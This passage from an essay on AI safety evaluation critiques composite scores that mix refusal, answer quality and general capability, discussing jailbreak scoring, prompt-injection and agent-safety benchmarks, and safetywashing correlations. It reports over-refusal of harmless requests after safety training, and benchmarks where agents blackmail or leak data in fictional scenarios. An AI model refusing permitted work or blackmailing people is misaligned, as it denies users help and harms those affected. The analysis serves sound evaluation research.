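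STREAM sets standards for how tests are reported, not for how good they are. A developer could satisfy it while using one grader for everything, provided it described the grading openly. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues treat red teaming and human uplift studies as different methods, and give only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix. STREAM's human baselines measure how people score without the model, so they are not evidence of uplift.

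### Scoring apart, analysing together

Evaluators may object that measuring the three constructs separately is expensive and hides how they interact. For example, a confident tone may lead users to trust an error they would otherwise have noticed. If one grader scores the text with its tone removed and another labels the tone, nobody has measured the combination, which may be what causes the harm.

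Keeping the three measurements apart takes less work than it seems to, at least for the deployed system. In the invented campaign, the content graders needed to read output from only 24 of the 100 conversations. Testing the safeguards-off model added another 100 texts, but a developer that makes no claim about ability can skip that test. A larger campaign could use separate graders for a random fifth of the conversations and use the results to estimate how much a single grader's judgement on one measure influences their judgement on the others. The expensive part is a human trial, which is required only for a claim about uplift.

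Interactions are a more serious worry, but evaluators can study them without combining the scores. Each conversation needs a record number that links its behaviour label, its tone, its content grade and, in a human trial, what the participant did next. The graders work separately, and an analyst joins the records once all the scores are final. Evaluators edit for tone only in the content graders' copy, so participants see the chatbot's original text.

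Suppose a trial of this kind records 200 answers about cell culture, along with whether the novice followed each one.

| Answer | Confident tone | Cautious tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 of 80 followed (90%) | 30 of 40 followed (75%) |
| Wrong | 34 of 40 followed (85%) | 14 of 40 followed (35%) |

Taken separately, the sheets would give three averages: 60 per cent of the answers were correct, 60 per cent were confident, and novices followed 75 per cent. Linking the records also shows that caution reduced compliance with good advice by 15 percentage points but prevented a great deal of compliance with bad advice, which a developer could use. An overall grade for "quality" from someone who had read the original answers would have hidden this, because one grader might reward a confident wrong answer for clarity while another might penalise it for recklessness.

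These figures alone wouldn't prove that tone caused the difference. The chatbot may have been cautious when its errors were obvious, and novices would have rejected those answers anyway. The researchers could test this by writing the same wrong answer in both tones and giving each novice one version at random, on a task where a mistake would ruin only a dish of cells.

ARIA's records already have much of the necessary structure, since each session links one tester to one application, one conversation and often a questionnaire. An analyst could count how many testers noticed the leaked spoilers that annotators found in field sessions, then check whether testers noticed them less often when the answer sounded confident.

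## What goes wrong when one score mixes them

An evaluator who has measured several constructs may still want to publish one number, a composite score computed from those measurements. For dangerous requests, a common composite gives a refusal 0 and any other response its quality rating, from 0 to 1.

Suppose two chatbots take the same test. Model A answers 20 per cent of the requests, and graders give each answer full marks. Model B answers every request, and graders give each answer 0.2 out of 1.

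| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 20% | 100% |
| Quality of those answers | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Composite | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Composite if the refusals disappear | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Quality of what a web search finds | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Models A and B have the same composite score but need different precautions. If someone steals a copy of each and trains it to stop refusing, A's score rises fivefold and B's stays the same.

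The last row adds a baseline, the quality of what users could find by searching the web. B's answers are no better than that, so B may contribute nothing new. People whom A refuses fall back on the web, so the average quality of what A's users get is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, compared with 0.20 for B's users. These figures are still ratings of texts, so they don't measure uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include such a baseline, and a reader who sees only the composite can't supply one.

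### Quality that graders never see

The table relies on the assumption that A would answer the other 80 per cent of requests just as well. The graders have no evidence for this, because they saw only the answers A gave.

Let *C* be 1 if a model answers a request and 0 if it refuses. Let *Q* be the quality of its answer, or the quality the answer would have had if the model had given one. The composite is the average of *C* × *Q*, and the definition of covariance gives

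E(*CQ*) = E(*C*)E(*Q*) + Cov(*C*, *Q*),

where E means the average over all requests. The covariance is positive if the model tends to answer the requests that it handles well. Graders see *Q* only when *C* is 1, so the average quality they report is

E(*CQ*) / E(*C*) = E(*Q*) + Cov(*C*, *Q*) / E(*C*).

Suppose a test has 50 easy prompts, on which the model's answers would rate 0.9, and 50 hard ones, on which they would rate 0.3. The true average is 0.6, but if the model refuses all the hard prompts, the graders report 0.9. The composite is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while compliance times true quality is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The difference of 0.15 is the covariance between compliance and quality. Dividing it by the compliance rate of 0.5 gives 0.3, the amount by which the graders overestimate quality.

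A model with the same knowledge and refusal rate that refused the easy prompts instead would have a measured quality of 0.3 and a composite of 0.15, a third of the other model's composite.

Evaluators can still calculate bounds on the true average. The missing answers could rate anywhere from 0 to 1, so it lies between E(*CQ*) and E(*CQ*) + 1 − E(*C*), which is 0.45 to 0.95 for the model that refuses the hard prompts and 0.2 to 1.0 for Model A. To narrow the range, they need a model with its safeguards off that answers every prompt.

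Invalid outputs, like refusals, can remove data from a score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. One of them, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. The audit's InjecAgent score covers only valid outputs, which made up 38.7 to 100 per cent of the total, depending on the model. The researchers therefore also calculated the score with every invalid output counted as safe, and then with every one counted as a successful attack.

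### Whether "convincing" means correct

Several later studies have reused a composite that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed for scoring jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests that it should refuse. They objected that many earlier evaluators counted any response without a refusal as a success, even if it was useless. Their formula is

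score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The evaluator then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to measure willingness and capability together, which makes sense if the question is whether a particular response gave an attacker anything useful.

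"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared its scoring formula with the judgement of five hired labellers on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's scores differed from the labellers' median by 0.077 on average, while scores based on searching for typical refusal phrases differed by 0.580. Much of the agreement came from responses that the labellers considered harmless. On the rest, the formula's average error was 0.196, still the lowest of the nine methods tested. The labellers gave each response only one overall rating, so the comparison can't show whether the ratings for specificity and convincingness are accurate.

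Neither rating measures whether the response is true. "Keep the incubator at 52 °C" is specific, and a judge that doesn't know the temperature is wrong may find it convincing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the scoring prompt, which instructs the judge to comment on "any errors or flaws" and to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A judge that notices an error can therefore lower the rating, but "convincing" reflects correctness only to the extent that the judge can spot mistakes, and a novice would probably miss the same mistakes the judge misses.

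Souly and colleagues could have checked correctness, because they chose questions with verifiable answers. They also chose questions to which anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the benchmark safe to publish, but it also means the web baseline is high for every question, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of uplift.

Later studies have changed how they use the rubric more than what it asks:

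- *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains convincingness as how "persuasive and well-reasoned" a response is, and treats low scores as refusal and high scores as compliance. On that reading Model B, which never refuses, would seem to refuse most of the time.
- The prompt in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) counts a response as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help the user. This keeps empty answers from scoring points, but it puts a judgement about quality into the item on refusal.
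- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the same rule and takes its refusal rate from that item alone. The rate may therefore include failed attempts to help. The paper prints the whole rubric because the judge rates all three items together.
- *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure of the model's safety, and keeps 0.5 as a threshold for more severe cases. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.125, so it counts the same as a perfect one under the main rule.

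None of these versions adds an item for correctness. The last study does run a separate safety judge and reports the two results side by side, so readers can see where the results differ.

Souly and colleagues found that most jailbreaks got a much lower combined score in their evaluation than in the papers that introduced them. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, but that score couldn't test this because it mixes ability with refusal. So they tried the same jailbreaks on a model trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, where there was no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

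### Safety scores that follow capability

A score can also mix constructs when no formula combines them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether benchmarks presented as safety tests mostly measure a model's general capability. If they do, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, hence the title.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score is each model's position along the first principal component, the single direction in which the models' results vary most. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance. The researchers then set the direction of every safety benchmark's scale so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score.

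| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | .33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −.67 |
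| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at .68 on average. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA were more closely related to general capability than two capability benchmarks typically were to each other. This is a failure of discriminant validity, as with the 1936 social intelligence test. Ren and colleagues call it a "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two measures differ because they have different names.

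They conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. Of their 22 main results for language models, ten have correlations with capability of .40 or more, six have correlations of −.40 or below, and six fall in between. They don't count the negative correlations as a problem, since a developer can't raise those scores by making the model more capable. That is right if the worry is misleading advertising, but for discriminant validity a correlation of −.88 is as bad as one of .88, because the score is almost a capability score in reverse. Desai and colleagues take this second view and ignore the sign when they test whether a benchmark is mislabelled.

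One fairness benchmark asks models to predict, from details such as age, education, race and gender, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and lowers the score if the predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may make more unequal predictions. Across models, those with more knowledge tended to score lower, and scores were more closely related to knowledge than to other measures of bias.

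Ren and colleagues' clearest example is the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lower is better. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims 80 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. Another model is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated but scores much worse, at 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In Ren and colleagues' data, accuracy correlated .96 with Brier scores and .20 with calibration error alone.

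A high correlation has more than one possible explanation. More capable models may be less prone to misconceptions, which would make the benchmark accurate but redundant. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post defending the analysis, raises another possibility, that the benchmark failed to capture the property its makers cared about. The post still recommends the correlation as a starting point for deciding which problems will shrink as models improve. One reader objected that the paper also relies on a benchmark's "slope" without defining it in the methods. Slope matters because a correlation doesn't show how much scores change as capability increases. If every model scores between 70 and 72, the ranking could match capability perfectly, but a good safety technique that raised a model to 85 could still stand out.

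The finding has partly held up with newer models. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. They report that their results hold for models released both before and after October 2024.

Wang, Han and colleagues' results are more mixed and depend on the metric and the models. In R-Judge, another of the four benchmarks, models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated .71 with a standard knowledge test. Their success at recognising the safe records correlated only .16 with it, down from .85 among the first nine models. In a different test, which measures whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models did worse (−.44 among 21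 models), but the correlation shrank to −.16 among 40. When few models are tested, an alarming correlation can easily be due to which models happened to be in the sample.

Their audit also contains a composite much like the one that began this section. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on a hard science test. The published safety score leaves out the benchmark's separate record of refusals, so readers can't tell from it whether the model refused the tasks, failed at them or both. Inability can't explain the whole ranking, since Mistral-Nemo did worse on the science test and scored only 0.35 for safety.

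### What the arithmetic hides

When evaluators add or average components, a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. In Souly and colleagues' formula, a detailed but wholly unconvincing answer (5 for detail, 1 for persuasiveness) scores 0.5, and so does a persuasive answer with no details (1 and 5). The difference would matter to someone trying to follow the answer. Useful compliance avoids this problem by requiring answers to pass separate thresholds for helpfulness and correctness.

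Compensation can also reward a model that doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, which is the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested. o3-mini, which recognised 97 per cent of the safe records, scored only 0.70.

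A combined score also requires somebody to choose the weights. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while an open model refuses 80 per cent and answers 90 per cent. With equal weights, the open model scores higher, 0.85 to 0.825. If refusing harmful requests gets 60 per cent of the weight, the cautious model scores higher, 0.85 to 0.84. The order changes at about 57 per cent, and the measurements provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

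Equal weights may not give the components equal influence. If models' refusal rates range from 10 to 90 per cent but their quality ratings all lie between 0.70 and 0.75, a simple average ranks them almost entirely by refusal. NIST's index takes the highest score from its three levels of testing, which avoids weighting them but can hide changes in the other two.

Changes over time can also cancel out. An update might raise the quality of a model's answers to dangerous requests from 0.4 to 0.8 but cut the share it answers from 50 to 25 per cent. The composite, the product of the two, would stay at 0.20, although anyone who got past the refusals would now get answers twice as good.

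### When the composite becomes the target

A developer who trains a model to lower this composite can make it refuse more or answer worse. Which change lowers the score more depends on where the model starts. For Model A, refusing one more request in a hundred lowers the score by 0.01, while lowering the quality of its answers by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.002. For Model B these figures are reversed. If behaviour and quality are equally easy to change, training will mostly teach A to refuse and B to give worse answers. Both models' scores might reach zero, but A would still have all its knowledge if it later stopped refusing.

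On harmless requests, the developer wants the composite to go up. If "I don't know" scores zero and a poor guess scores 0.2, training favours the guess. If the formula also rewards convincing answers, training favours them whether or not they are right.

Training can also change components that nobody meant to change. Chen and colleagues studied why models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, even when their training data show the correct, helpful reply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adjustments that teach the model to refuse harmful requests were more similar to those that would teach it to refuse the harmless ones than to those that would teach it to answer them. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also pushes it towards refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. A developer who tracked only a combined safety score might see it rise and miss the unwanted refusals.

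Salaudeen and colleagues compare training towards a poorly chosen score with "teaching to the test". Warning people about the score's limits may not help much. Ren and colleagues say that image-recognition researchers once had robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later drifted back to measures that didn't. They recommend building the control into the metric. Calibration error does this by keeping only the calibration part of the Brier score.

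### The case for a single number

People often need a ranking or a cut-off to make a decision. A company that can release only one of two models has to rank them. Regulators face the same problem, and Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If evaluators publish five scores and no rule for combining them, decision-makers will combine them anyway, perhaps with different weights for each model. With a published formula, others can at least criticise the weights, and the same weights apply to every model.

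This is a good argument, and the evidence in this section doesn't refute it. Wang, Han and colleagues, for instance, tested whether one benchmark can stand in for another, and say they did not test deliberate combinations of benchmarks. Their results are evidence against treating a model's AgentHarm score as a measure of its general safety, but not against an index that includes AgentHarm.

A scale has several items that all reflect one trait. For example, five questions about spiders might all reflect a fear of them. The trait affects every answer, so the answers should correlate, and dropping a question makes the scale less precise without changing what it measures. An index, by contrast, is defined by its parts. A cost-of-living index includes rent, food and transport, whose prices needn't rise together, and dropping rent would change what the index means. The Apgar score for newborn babies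 is also an index.

The two need different evidence. The maker of a scale has to show that one trait accounts for most of the agreement among the items. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports such evidence for a set of benchmarks on recent models, where a single component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. A single number could summarise those rankings fairly well, but the pattern alone doesn't show what the number measures. It could reflect one underlying ability, or developers improving everything at once as they spend more on training.

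The parts of a harm index don't need to correlate, because a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answers are distinct causes of harm. The index's maker instead has to justify which causes it includes and how it combines them. It would be inconsistent to defend a composite score as an index when its parts don't correlate, and then describe models with high scores as having more of a trait called "dangerousness".

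### When a product estimates expected harm

The most defensible formula for expected harm is a product, because a person has to ask, get an answer, succeed with it and cause some amount of damage, and each step depends on the ones before it. A composite of compliance and quality resembles part of this product, but it leaves out how often people ask, how likely they are to succeed with the answer and how much damage they would cause.

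Each factor has to be a probability or an amount. A quality rating of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of people would succeed with the answer. The true figure might be 2 per cent, or zero if the answer is a well-written protocol with one error that makes it fail. To convert ratings into success rates, an evaluator needs data on how often people succeed using rated answers, at least for a harmless proxy task.

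The estimate also has to subtract the web baseline, as the uplift formula does. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, and 2 per cent would succeed using the web alone. One model answers 20 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those succeed. Another answers everybody, and 2 per cent succeed. Multiplying the answer rate by the success rate gives both models the same score, since each model's answers lead to 20 successes. But compared with the web alone, the first model adds 1,000 × 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 16 successes and the second adds none.

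Because of the covariance problem, multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose half of all requests could lead to 1 unit of harm and half to 100 units, and a model answers all the minor requests and refuses all the serious ones. Multiplying the share it answers by the average harm gives 0.5 × 50.5 = 25.25 units per request. The correct figure is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A model that did the reverse would also get 25.25, but its correct figure would be 50. The evaluator can avoid this error by calculating the product separately for each kind of request and then adding the results.

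The expected-harm product should also include the number of attempts, which may rise if a model gains a reputation for answering. Nobody has good figures for how many deliberate attacks are attempted or how much damage each success would cause. For these attacks, the product is therefore mostly a way to make assumptions explicit, and its result should be a range.

A ranking can hold despite much of this uncertainty. If one model answers every kind of request less often than another, and helps less when it does answer, it ranks as safer whatever the number of attempts and the damage per success. When each model scores better on a different component, as with the cautious and the open model, an evaluator can report the weight at which the order changes. A company choosing between those two then has to decide whether refusing harmful requests deserves more than 57 per cent of the weight.
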